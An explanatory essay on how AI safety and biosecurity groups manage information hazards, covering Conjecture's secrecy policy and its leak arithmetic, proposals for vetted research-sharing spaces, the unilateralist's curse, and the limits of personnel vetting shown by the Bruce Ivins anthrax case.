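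Members also affect one another's reliability, and this can matter more than the newcomer's own. By Conjecture's account, stressed and isolated people are more likely to talk. If the ninth member is good company and raises the other eight from 98% to 98.5%, the chance that nobody leaks rises to 87%, so admitting her makes the group safer. But if a longer list makes the secret feel less secret and the other eight slip to 97.5%, the chance falls to 80%. Nobody can measure reliability to half a percentage point, so a group can't use the formula to decide a close case, but it is still useful as a warning about large groups.

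### Getting a secret out again

Making a project secret at Conjecture is much easier than releasing it. Anyone may ask the coordinator to start a project as a secret, and he agrees by default and has to justify a refusal. Conjecture wants every new project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start out secret.

A project can move from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. It can become public only if all the members agree again and a strong majority of trusted outside advisers approve.

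Because individual probabilities compound, larger groups are both more likely to leak and slower to release anything. Suppose ten people, including the coordinator, consider a project that is safe to share, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. All ten will agree only 35% of the time. If making the project public then requires a second, independent vote, the chance of passing both is 12%. People who said yes once will probably say yes again, so the true chance is likely higher, but it can't exceed 35%.

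Admitting the new engineer also adds another veto, a drawback that the leak arithmetic leaves out. If each member has a 90% chance of agreeing to a safe release, adding her as the ninth member lowers the chance that everyone agrees from 43% to 39%. On these made-up figures, she raises the chance that harmless work stays secret by more than she raises the chance that dangerous work leaks.

One argument for a strict rule is that publication can't be undone. If any member could release the work alone, the most careless person would decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But Conjecture's rule gets stricter as the list of people who know about a project grows, regardless of how dangerous the project is. One reader of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* noticed the odd result that the more people in the company know a secret, the harder it is to share it with the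 rest. The reader wanted a rule that tightened more slowly than the group grew.

Another reader opposed decisions by consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast. This reader preferred to make one person responsible for the decision, or to let members overrule that person if enough of them object.

Requiring eight votes out of ten would remove most of the problem. A safe release would pass 93% of the time if each member were 90% likely to approve it. A dangerous release would pass about once in 600 attempts if each member had a 30% chance of missing the danger. These figures again assume that members judge independently. Ten colleagues who have all heard the same optimistic briefing could easily be wrong together, which is a good reason to keep the outside advisers.

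The reader who disliked consensus warned that consulting the advisers, which Conjecture expected to take days, might take months, and suggested getting them to promise an answer within, say, a month. The advisers would also need to see the work before voting on whether to share it more widely, so more people would see it before any decision was made.

### One coordinator and no definition

Several objections concerned the coordinator. Someone who has great power over a project but isn't in regular contact with it tends to slow it down, and Leahy was also running a company. A reader therefore proposed deadlines, which the published policy does not include. The coordinator would answer a question about sharing private information the same day, ideally within three hours. He would decide within two days whether someone could join a secret project, and give an opinion within five working days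 on changing a project's level. The reader expected that without these limits, teams would put off asking and bring in useful colleagues months late.

Readers also worried that if Leahy alone knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, so one comment recommended that two people know everything. By the leak formula, this would raise the risk of a leak no more than adding one name to each list. The second person could also notice if the first was making a mistake.

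In June 2023 two anonymous critics went further in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described Conjecture's rules as a fairly standard way to compartmentalise research, similar to those of hedge funds or classified projects, and among the most restrictive at any AI company. They objected that the rules concentrated power in the chief executive. They argued that staff who don't know what much of the company is doing can't judge its strategy, tell whether it is making AI more dangerous, or resign in protest over a a project they don't know about. The critics pointed to Google, which withdrew from the military project Maven after its employees protested.

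The critics also thought the rules were easy to undo because, as far as they knew, either Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn them. The founders held most of the voting shares, and venture capital investors owned about a third of the company. Leahy had changed his mind more than once about releasing language models, so the critics did not want to rely on the rules surviving commercial pressure.

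Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point, and its published reply does not address the criticism of the coordinator's role. It did say that it had discussed its plans in 2022 with about 15 people who advised on grants, which it described as a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had gone through. The critics were anonymous, and some of their charges against Leahy rest on sources they would not identify. But anyone can check their argument about the coordinator against the text of the policy, and it holds up, because the policy protects a project from its members' carelessness but leaves the coordinator's reputation as the only protection from his bad judgment.

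Another reader complained that Conjecture had described a process without explaining how to tell whether an idea is hazardous. This is true apart from the five examples. Conjecture leaves the decision to the project leader and the coordinator, and advises staff to assume an idea is dangerous when in doubt.

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, proposed a much stricter test in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He argued that people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference, works on real systems at scale, is new to the field, and has no bearing on safety. He doesn't name Conjecture, and he presents his argument as a summary of what he had seen in the AI safety community.

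His main point is that secrecy removes the feedback that would show people they are wrong. Several times, colleagues told him they had an extremely dangerous idea, and when he finally heard it, he recognised it from the published literature, where it had appeared for years with mixed results. His colleagues had not searched the literature. Someone who has decided not to pursue an idea sees little point in spending days checking whether it is new. If this is common, a rule that makes projects secret by default will leave a company with many secrets that aren't worth keeping, each with its own list and its own vetoes.

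Millidge's test could miss ideas that are dangerous only in future systems. One reply compared today's AI systems to aeroplanes and a future, more powerful kind of AI to a rocket that nobody has built yet. Early rocket parts would not make any aeroplane fly faster, so a test that requires results on existing systems would pass them as harmless. Testing an idea at scale also means building the thing that the group is afraid of and letting more people see it. A search of the published literature has neither drawback, and Conjecture could have required one before making a project secret. Its procedure does include a question about the form in which information about the project already exists, but the examples given are the company's own notes, code and forum posts.

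Conjecture wanted access to secrets to have nothing to do with status, and pointed out that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Millidge thought status played a part anyway, because people admire someone who claims to have an idea too dangerous to share, and nobody can check the claim. Millidge added that senior people usually see more secrets and also decide what counts as one. Conjecture's rules did let senior people decide what counted as a secret.

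He also argued that an organisation should trust its employees, or it should not have hired them. Conjecture has the better argument, because it worried mostly about accidental leaks, which honest people can cause too. It could therefore keep a new engineer off an access list without suspecting her of anything.

### What became of the policy

Conjecture planned to discuss the rules with all its staff every quarter. One reader asked for a public follow-up after about six months, but noted that Conjecture might find it hard to give one without leaking something. The first update came sooner, when Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that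 had done so privately, while AI companies kept releasing more capable models.

This was a poor result for a document meant partly to help organisations trust one another, though four months is not long. The review doesn't mention how many projects were secret, how long admissions took, or whether anything leaked. It does say that Conjecture had spent too long polishing its work and now meant to publish faster and less perfectly to get more criticism. Hazardous information was an exception and would stay compartmentalised.

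Conjecture later put an edited version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), on its own website. It still has the original month at the top, and nearly all the rules are the same. In July 2022 the company had said it was considering four outside advisers, including Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and was still asking people whether they would serve. The edited version still requires approval from outside advisers but no longer names any. The company had also promised to write better guidelines, after a few months' trial, for choosing a project's level. The edited version omits that promise and adds no new guidelines.

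The edited version still names Leahy as coordinator but replaces his colleagues' names with job titles in the main list of successors. The change turned out to be useful. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. If he was still coordinator when he stepped down, the one person who knew all of Conjecture's secrets now works somewhere else. He is unlikely to pass them to an AI developer, but the published rules don't specifically address the secrets a departing coordinator takes with him, beyond the nondisclosure agreement that everyone signs. They only cover who takes over the role.

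## Proposals for a vetted space shared by independent alignment researchers

Conjecture could fire an employee who leaked a secret on purpose, but an alignment researcher who works alone on a grant has no employer. She may also never have signed anything or met anyone who could advise her.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, posted in September 2022 by an independent researcher using the name porby, describes situations in which a researcher might need to discuss work privately. In one imagined case, someone finds a trick that makes a small language model train extremely fast on a single workstation. The trick might help with safety research and would certainly help AI companies. The finder feels obliged to tell somebody but has no close working relationships in the field. The only option porby can think of is a panicked email to Yudkowsky. In another case, a researcher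 wants to know whether anyone has already tried a project based on obscure published work, but asking on a public forum would draw attention to that work.

Several people have proposed ways for independent alignment researchers to share ideas safely, but they say much more about why access should be limited than about how anyone would get it.

### Kosoy's call for a common policy

Before Conjecture published its policy, Kosoy, who later objected to MIRI's rule about hidden projects, had argued that it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. She wanted alignment researchers to debate the matter in public and agree on guidelines about whom to ask for advice, which narrow circle should see a dangerous result, and what precautions to take when testing a new algorithm. She said she did not have good answers, and she did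 not specify who should belong to the narrow circle.

She expected the right amount of secrecy to change over time. As long as no single group can build safe advanced AI alone, researchers need one another's results and should publish most of them. Once one group might be able to do it alone, the case for secrecy is stronger.

In the discussion that followed, Kosoy sketched a way to rate results by how much of the remaining gap to very powerful AI they fill, how close they are to a practical method, and how much they would surprise people in the field. But a good list of what is still missing would itself advance AI capabilities, so the guidelines might have to be secret, which would make them hard to debate or spread.

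The policy would be voluntary, because nobody could enforce it. Kosoy suggested that people who pledged to follow it would earn a little more trust, and that the most trusted would hear about some unpublished work. Someone who leaked that work would presumably stop hearing about it, which is a mild penalty. A pledge is also weak evidence of discretion, since a careless person can sincerely make one.

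One researcher warned that guidelines written without the wider AI field would make people there defensive. Kosoy replied that those were the very people she wanted to withhold things from. In another reply, someone asked for something more modest, a public list of trusted people willing to give advice in confidence. Such a list would have helped porby's imagined researcher more than guidelines, since she already suspects that her trick is dangerous and needs to know whom to tell.

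### A restricted hub, and a space joined by contract

Porby proposed a central hub where anyone could submit a question, a paper or code, but only a few explicitly approved people could read what others had submitted. The most sensitive material would be open to only a handful of them. Readers would also sign secrecy contracts, so a leaker would face legal action. Access could not depend on trustworthiness alone, because a company would not want even trustworthy employees of a rival to read its submissions.

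Most members of the hub would be unable to see each other's work, so someone with wide access would have to read every submission and tell people when their projects overlapped. Porby contacted about a dozen people in the field and found nobody who was enthusiastic about doing that job. The few people knowledgeable and trusted enough to do it were busy with research. None of the people porby contacted had a problem that the hub would clearly solve, and porby expected large organisations to submit only what they would have published anyway.

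In January 2023 Roman Leventov suggested a simpler version. He worried that independent researchers were studying outdated models and repeating safety work that others had finished but not published. Under his plan, an AI safety lab, or preferably a group of labs, would open a private research space to outsiders. Members would sign nondisclosure and noncompete agreements and accept limits on publishing. They would have no salary or boss, but they would all have access to the same documents and chat. Because everyone would share one space, nobody would have to take on the unwanted job of connecting people across levels.

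The labs would decide whom to admit, but Leventov did not say on what evidence. Porby, who liked the plan, asked him about this. The space could accept anyone who had passed a grant-maker's checks, or run its own checks so that a grant-maker's mistake would not also get someone into the space. It could also rely on references or good LessWrong posts. The agreement Leventov proposed would give the labs a legal claim against anyone who leaked.

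Leventov saw problems with his own plan. Academics want to publish, so mostly independent researchers would join, and he thought some of them worked independently because they were less able or less involved. Their contribution might not be worth the extra risk of a leak. He thought a group of labs would make the plan more worthwhile, partly because the labs could learn from one another, but this would also put the secrets of several labs in one place.

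### Leake's plea for silence

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake made the strictest proposal in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). She argued that nearly any idea about AI might be dangerous if it spread, and that researchers should discuss such ideas only in private with trusted alignment researchers. Far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and they have more money, so a published idea that helps both groups may do harm overall. She applied this even to ideas already in print, since drawing more attention to them might still speed up AI development.

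She made some exceptions. Research on what goals an AI should have seemed safer to her than research on how to give it those goals, and she was happy for people to publish work that helps readers reason better.

Leake wrote that no infrastructure existed for sharing research privately. She advised readers to keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too hard, to do something other than think about AI. Her proposal therefore has no admission procedure. Each researcher decides whom to trust, and a leaker loses at most the trust of the people who find out.

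One critic replied with a rough calculation. More than ten times as many people work directly on making AI more powerful as on making it safer, so if the two groups are equally able, AI would advance less than 10% faster even if every safety researcher switched sides. Silence would therefore do more harm than good if it slowed safety research by half. Another reader answered that safety research sometimes helps developers far more than its size would suggest, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The reader credited this method with turning OpenAI's text predictors into a useful product. The critic doubted that this was typical. The calculation is a good argument against silence about ordinary research, but it barely applies to the rare idea that would help a developer more than years of ordinary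 work.

Another reply to Leake contained the most detailed plan for catching a leaker. Members of a forum would see only the title and abstract of a sensitive post until they declared that they would read it. The author, the administrators and other members could then see who had read what. A new member would need an endorsement from an existing one, and the system would raise an alarm if anyone endorsed too many people too quickly. If someone read an unusual number of posts, the system could freeze their access while other members talked to them. The person who proposed this thought that if the reader turned out to be an innocent, keen newcomer, members would be happy to get to know them.

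Someone pointed out that a member could still take screenshots of a few posts and pass them on. The plan would limit how much one spy could take, which helps protect a large library but does little to protect a single dangerous idea that fits in a paragraph.

### How ten careful people publish a bad idea

Anyone admitted to a shared space could also decide, in good faith, that something in it ought to be public. Suppose ten people know an idea that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that someone publishes it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The arithmetic is the same as in Conjecture's leak formula, but here the idea gets out through misjudgment rather than carelessness.

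The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful, and each person's estimate of *V* contains a random error. A person wrongly favours a harmful action when their error makes the estimate positive. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest one determines whether anyone acts.

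Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the action, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. If *V* is −3, the chance that at least one of ten people acts is only about 1%. So the danger is greatest with moderately harmful ideas, because well-meaning people can more easily mistake them for good ones.

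Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. It is still hard to say whether he was wrong to speak, but he decided without knowing what others in his position thought.

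The simplest remedy is to consult the others first. But if the idea itself is dangerous, consulting people who don't already know it helps spread it. Independent researchers also often don't know who else has had the idea, so they don't know whom to consult.

A person can also set a higher bar for acting on their own judgment. Someone who wants to publish should ask why everyone else who knows the idea has kept quiet. In a version of the model where actions are good as often as they are bad, a person deciding alone could act on any estimated value above zero, but each of four people should act only if they estimate the value at 1 or more.

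Another remedy is for everyone to defer to a group decision, even if they privately disagree. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote, though they note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because only one person's error would count. People who can't contact one another can imagine how the vote would go and act on that. An isolated researcher could try this, but she would have to guess the opinions of people she has never met.

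Voting works extremely well if people make independent mistakes. With ten people who are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to publish is about three in a million. But if all ten take their opinion from one respected researcher who is wrong 5% of the time, the vote is also wrong 5% of the time. Even a partly shared bias does a lot of damage. If there is a 3% chance that everyone makes the same mistake, and separate mistakes make up the rest of each person's 5%, the vote is wrong about 3% of the time. That is still better than the roughly 21% error rate if any one member could decide to publish, but it is roughly ten thousand times the error rate of ten independent voters.

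Alignment researchers have some reason to worry about shared bias. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described a field where people in a few offices in London and the San Francisco Bay Area work, live and date together, and a small circle of donors pays for much of the research. Transformer's own main funder is one of those donors. Friends can still disagree, but the opinions of a panel drawn from the same few offices are probably not fully independent.

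A group can also agree too easily that something is dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, as under Conjecture's unanimity rule, so the group tends to act less often than it should.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues had acknowledged this difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and he would probably have lost a vote among the officials who could read them. But people may remember those who did good alone better than those who blundered alone. Ellsberg's colleagues also had careers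 to protect, so their silence was poor evidence about whether the leak served the public good. One commenter on the objection recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is good advice for a private forum as long as dissenting members keep their access.

### Who would be left out

One reader asked Leake how researchers could establish themselves without publishing anything. This is a serious problem for any closed group, because published work is its best evidence about strangers. If everyone followed her advice, current members would have to admit people they already knew or rely on interviews. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for an independent research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar was "just so much easier" than vetting a random person from the internet. This preference is understandable, but it makes the shared bias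 worse.

Leaving people out also reduces the feedback researchers get. Transformer reports that academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, don't engage much with the main academic venues and reinvent existing methods. If that happens while most of the research is public, it would probably happen more in a private forum, where the academics could not see the work and point out the duplication.

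Beren Millidge, whose test for dangerous ideas was much stricter than Conjecture's, also argued that alignment needs many people building on one another's work. He wrote that if later advances had been shared only with the machine learning experts of 2012, almost everyone who has since contributed would have been shut out. He expected a trusted panel to be overwhelmed with requests and to miss most of the important ideas. His critics replied that a few people sometimes create the central ideas of a field and others mostly apply them, as happened when Claude Shannon founded information theory. Even if they are right, the panel would have to recognise those people in advance, and it might have overlooked someone like Einstein, who was working in a patent office when he made his early discoveries.

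One compromise would let outsiders submit ideas without joining the space. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* suggests that a trusted group publish an email address for capability-advancing ideas and, to discourage cranks, accept only submissions with a working demonstration. A panel would forward the important ones. The group would get ideas from strangers at little risk, but the strangers would have to build something potentially dangerous before getting any advice, and might never get a reply.

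*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours a central organisation, open internally but closed to outsiders, where all the best researchers would work. It describes an earlier hope that MIRI would be that organisation. By Taylor's account, however, MIRI's researchers could not freely ask even each other about their projects.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* raises a more radical objection, that no circle can last because a secret is stable only when zero people, one person or everyone knows it. It adds that nothing is terribly dangerous once everybody understands it, so a secret shared by a few people mainly gives them power over the rest. It concludes that anyone who knows a dangerous idea and strongly suspects that someone else does too should make it public after warning the government.

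The first step is mistaken because a secret can be worth keeping for decades even if it eventually gets out. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when a magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. The second step is also doubtful, because even if everyone knows about an attack, there may be no one who can defend against it. A commenter on the post agreed that secrets get out but preferred to warn only the people who could reduce the danger, though a researcher with no contacts would still have to find them.

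### What people actually built

There is no public evidence that anyone built porby's hub or Leventov's research space, although the members of a successful one would have little reason to advertise it. The private channels that people did create are smaller or have a different purpose.

A newcomer who had just received a grant told porby about a Slack channel for writing up ideas as they came, where a mentor could look in and comment at any time. The channel had no mentor, because some of the ideas might be harmful and the newcomer didn't know whom to add. Porby didn't know either. Few people have both the knowledge and the trustworthiness to advise on such ideas, and porby had dropped several lines of research for that reason.

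Leake built a tool for her own website that let her choose who could decrypt certain posts related to capabilities. It is sensible for an author who already knows her readers, but it can't help her find new ones, and a reader who has decrypted a post can copy it.

Another group, the Alignment Ecosystem Slack, was invitation-only, and people who wanted to join sent an organiser an overview of their involvement in the field. Its organisers also planned a separate group for grant-makers, who would have to show that they had directed at least $10,000 towards alignment. Such funding is unusually clear evidence of commitment, but it doesn't show that someone will keep sensitive ideas private.

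The best-established vetted space is the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong. Its membership rules help keep the discussion good, but they restrict only who can post. Anyone can read the forum, so the rules would not keep a dangerous idea from anyone. In late 2025, according to Transformer, new members still had to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. In a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a member of the site's team explained that applications provided information for future decisions, so applicants should not expect a quick answer. Moderators also avoided deciding on applications alone.

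In April 2026, *In-person AI safety communities*, part of a directory of the field, listed a very active Slack group run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses. Only people invited to take or facilitate its courses can join. The group gives an isolated researcher somewhere to meet people, which was half of what porby's imagined researcher lacked. Taking a course shows interest in AI safety, though, and reveals very little about whether someone can keep a secret.

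## What newcomers to biosecurity are told, and how far vetting can be trusted

BlueDot Impact, whose AI safety students can join that Slack group, also teaches a course on pandemics. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) advises the course's participants on what to leave out of their conversations. Bakerlee and Alexanian mostly try to stop beginners from producing dangerous ideas, whereas MIRI and Conjecture tried to control who heard them.

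Bakerlee and Alexanian are concerned with information hazards that could make a global biological catastrophe more likely. They worry that well-meaning discussion groups, even groups of beginners, could end up doing most of the brainstorming about the most extreme disasters, because many people who work on biosecurity do not focus on them.

One piece of evidence that talk can give people ideas is a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple such weapons were to make. This is a clear case of an attention hazard. But it is better evidence against public warnings than against private seminars, which al-Qaeda could not have overheard.

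Bakerlee and Alexanian also think beginners gain little from studying specific threats. A programmer who finds a software flaw can usually fix it, but many biological weaknesses are far harder to fix. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines would help against a wide range of diseases, so learning about one more threat often wouldn't change anyone's plans.

### Six recommendations and a list of safe topics

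The first recommendation to newcomers is to avoid brainstorming new ways to cause harm with biology. If they need an example of a threat, they should use a well-known historical one, such as smallpox or the Soviet weapons programme. They should concentrate on defences that work against many threats and have few drawbacks. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, they should consult someone more experienced before taking any significant step alone, even publishing a blog post. They should intervene kindly when a conversation drifts towards hazardous ideas. Finally, they should use the reading list and ask for help.

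The offer of help includes names, contact details and a form that people can fill in anonymously. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people not to describe the hazard itself in the form, since they can arrange a phone call or something more secure for that. Porby's imagined AI researcher had nobody like this to tell about her training trick. The guidance also mentions that Alexanian does not make grants in the field, presumably because a beginner may not want to confess a slip to someone who could later decide on their funding.

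A rule against discussing hazards is hard for beginners to follow, because they often can't recognise them. Some will say too much and others will be afraid to say anything. Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore list topics that seem safe to them and to experienced colleagues, and for several of these they say where the safe part ends.

| Generally safe to discuss | Better avoided |
|---|---|
| A hypothetical virus that kills 99% of the people it infects and spreads like measles | The biology that might produce such a virus |
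| The general idea of a weapon that targets particular people | Specific ways to make one |
| The fact that some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders badly | The names of those suppliers |
| How much AI language models help with well-known biological weapons | Information about their ability to invent new ones |

Other safe topics include published experiments that caused public controversy and the fact that laboratories quite often release dangerous organisms by accident. The list works because almost everything on it is already well known, so beginners can use it without judging how dangerous a topic is. It helps less with new ideas, where their only guidance is the rule against brainstorming. The list also goes out of date. Its entry on language models refers to what they could do in early 2024, and describing what today's models can do might be less safe.

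If a conversation goes wrong anyway, a participant can interrupt and say they are uncomfortable. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend that groups agree beforehand that anyone may do this. A participant can also replace the threat under discussion with a historical one, or with an imaginary disease whose workings nobody tries to explain. They can change the subject without giving a reason, since calling an idea dangerous draws attention to it. Or they can do nothing at the time and perhaps speak to the facilitator or the other person later.

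If people interrupt only when they hear something truly dangerous, every interruption marks an idea as worth remembering, which is the problem that redirecting is meant to avoid. A group reveals less if it interrupts fairly often, including over things that turn out to be harmless.

These methods suit a conversation that has drifted. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that they have no good general advice for two people who have thought about the risk and still disagree. They also agree with the complaint that such caution is awful for clear thinking and makes it harder for new people to work out what is going on. They expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with them. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, mid-career and senior biosecurity experts differ on whether current practice is too cautious or not cautious enough.

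The guidance is for reading groups and offers little help to an institution that already holds a dangerous result. The research organisation RAND has since developed a toolkit for decisions about disclosing such results, described in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025).

### What it costs to reveal a threat ten years early

Bakerlee and Alexanian support their caution with a calculation they call contrived. Suppose a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody reveals it now, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the world will be exposed to it for 20 years. If it becomes common knowledge today, the exposure lasts 30 years, which is 50% longer. Assuming the risk grows in proportion to time, they conclude that revealing the design today could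 add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

The 50% is right, but the 2.5 percentage points are a mistake. If the total risk is *R*, the design contributes 0.05*R*, and revealing it early adds half of that, 0.025*R*, which is 2.5% of the total risk. If the total risk is 4%, the design accounts for 0.2 percentage points and early disclosure adds 0.1, raising the total to 4.1%. The published figure is 25 times too large in this case. It would be right only if the total risk were already 100%, but then the risk could not increase.

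The corrected figure still supports caution, because 0.1 percentage points is an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a global catastrophe. But it assumes everybody learns about the design, and most conversations between eight students stay within the group. If there is a 1% chance that the idea becomes common knowledge, the extra risk is one in 100,000. Even that estimate assumes the students have thought of something responsible for a twentieth of all the danger. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that a single discussion is unlikely to do significant harm, and they worry mainly about what would happen if such discussions became normal.

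The calculation also leaves out what defenders might do with the ten extra years. On the same assumptions, early disclosure would do as much good as harm if it led to defences that nobody would otherwise have built and that cut the yearly danger by a third. Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that public disclosure often achieves this, but they think it is sometimes right to tell a few people who could develop a countermeasure.

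Bakerlee and Alexanian respond to the objection that a ten-year delay is too long because someone less responsible might reveal the idea sooner. They point out that some ideas are surprisingly slow to emerge, and that Charles Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Alfred Russel Wallace did. That is fair, although people more often cite Darwin and Wallace to show that two people can have the same idea independently. A group rarely knows whether others will take 20 years to reach its idea or have already had it.

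### The same advice for people who trust one another

Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage brainstorming threats in private, even among a few careful friends who think they can do it safely, and ask anyone considering it to talk to them first. Part of their reason is that vetting people for trustworthiness is "actually really hard", and that some people who passed official vetting have proved seriously untrustworthy.

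Their examples include Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Bunn and Sagan note in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that he passed lie detector tests. Another example is Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for mailing anthrax, though Bakerlee and Alexanian write "allegedly". They also mention people who were just reckless, including US soldiers who exposed nuclear weapons secrets through flashcard apps. The soldiers are probably the most relevant example for a small research group, because they were presumably trying to learn their jobs, and a check for bad intentions would find nothing wrong with them.

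Bakerlee and Alexanian don't object to every exercise of this kind. AI companies and researchers test whether language models could help people misuse biology, and they considered the published work they knew of in March 2024 fairly responsible. Those tests mostly concern known dangers and can lead a developer or a government to make changes. A reading group that invents a new threat usually can't do anything about it. So whether a session is worth the risk depends on both who attends and what anyone could do with the result.

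One argument for private brainstorming is that people need to understand specific threats to decide what to work on. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that they have both been able to think about priorities using mostly historical examples. But both already knew the field well, and a beginner can't check their claim without doing the brainstorming they advise against.

### The case of Bruce Ivins

In October and November 2001, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax after someone posted letters containing the spores, and five of them died. The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, who had worked since 1980 at the army's main biodefence laboratory, in Maryland. He died of an overdose in July 2008 after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so he never stood trial. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

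The scientific evidence for this is disputed. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the bureau's methods. It found that the genetic tests were consistent with the spores having come from a flask kept at Ivins's laboratory but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. In *Anthrax* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported that one of the FBI's four contractors had skipped a key step in checking its genetic test and that the FBI had failed to measure the uncertainty in its evidence. Neither body reviewed the rest of the criminal case or took a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

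The army's vetting of Ivins failed by its own standards, whether or not he sent the letters. After his death, a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists studied his medical records. CBS News reported in *Panel* that the panel found he already had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him, and that he had left it off his medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but the background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. According to the panel, his history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance and so kept him away from anthrax.

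The panel was not entirely independent, since the Justice Department had asked for it and its chairman had consulted for the FBI during the investigation. But whether or not Ivins was guilty, the investigators vetting him had the name of the right person and didn't call her, which makes him an odd example of how hard vetting is.

It is harder to say what they should have done with her answers. The panel wanted the military to train investigators to look into signs of mental illness, according to CBS News (2011). That would have helped in Ivins's case if he was guilty. As a general rule, it would also exclude a great many people who would never hurt anyone, and there is little evidence that it would catch many dangerous people.

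### What the official reviews concluded

The accusation against Ivins prompted two American reviews of the people who work with "select agents", dangerous organisms and toxins that federal rules restrict. These workers already had to pass a check in which the FBI searched databases for things such as criminal convictions and links to terrorism. The reviews were *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), which the National Research Council wrote before it reviewed the anthrax evidence.

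By then the government had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192, or about 0.6%. Rejections are still rare, and the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported denying access to 18 people in 2024. Perhaps laboratories turn unsuitable people away before they apply, or perhaps the check lets dangerous people through. The Council's committee pointed out that the rejection rate can't show which is true, because nobody knows how many dangerous people applied.

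NSABB considered adding psychological tests, credit checks, medical examinations and full security clearances. It found little evidence that any of them would identify a person who planned to misuse a pathogen. Psychological tests can often detect a major mental illness, but NSABB thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for them to detect malicious intent. Large debts might make someone easier to bribe, but many graduate students have them.

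The Council's committee reached a similar view and found no "silver bullet". Honesty questionnaires do predict theft and other ordinary misconduct at work, but the committee knew of no research linking their results to the kinds of betrayal that worry security agencies. It also cited a review that found mental illness no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. The panel on Ivins had found warnings by looking back at one man's records, but the committee had to consider how many harmless people have similar records.

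Both reviews also described drawbacks of screening. NSABB opposed a compulsory national programme, fearing that it would drive talented young researchers into other fields and that heavy security might increase the danger by isolating scientists from their colleagues. The Council's committee warned of false confidence, giving the example of a company that starts testing applicants for honesty, takes down its security cameras and ends up with more theft. A small group makes the same mistake if it vets its members carefully and then lets them keep everything on their laptops.

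NSABB preferred to rely on attentive leaders and on colleagues who report worrying behaviour. It had rejected formal tests because nobody had shown that they worked, but it accepted this alternative largely because the people it consulted kept recommending it. The Council's committee had somewhat better support, since research on violence and espionage suggests that people usually give some sign before they act. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their organisations had ignored the signs.

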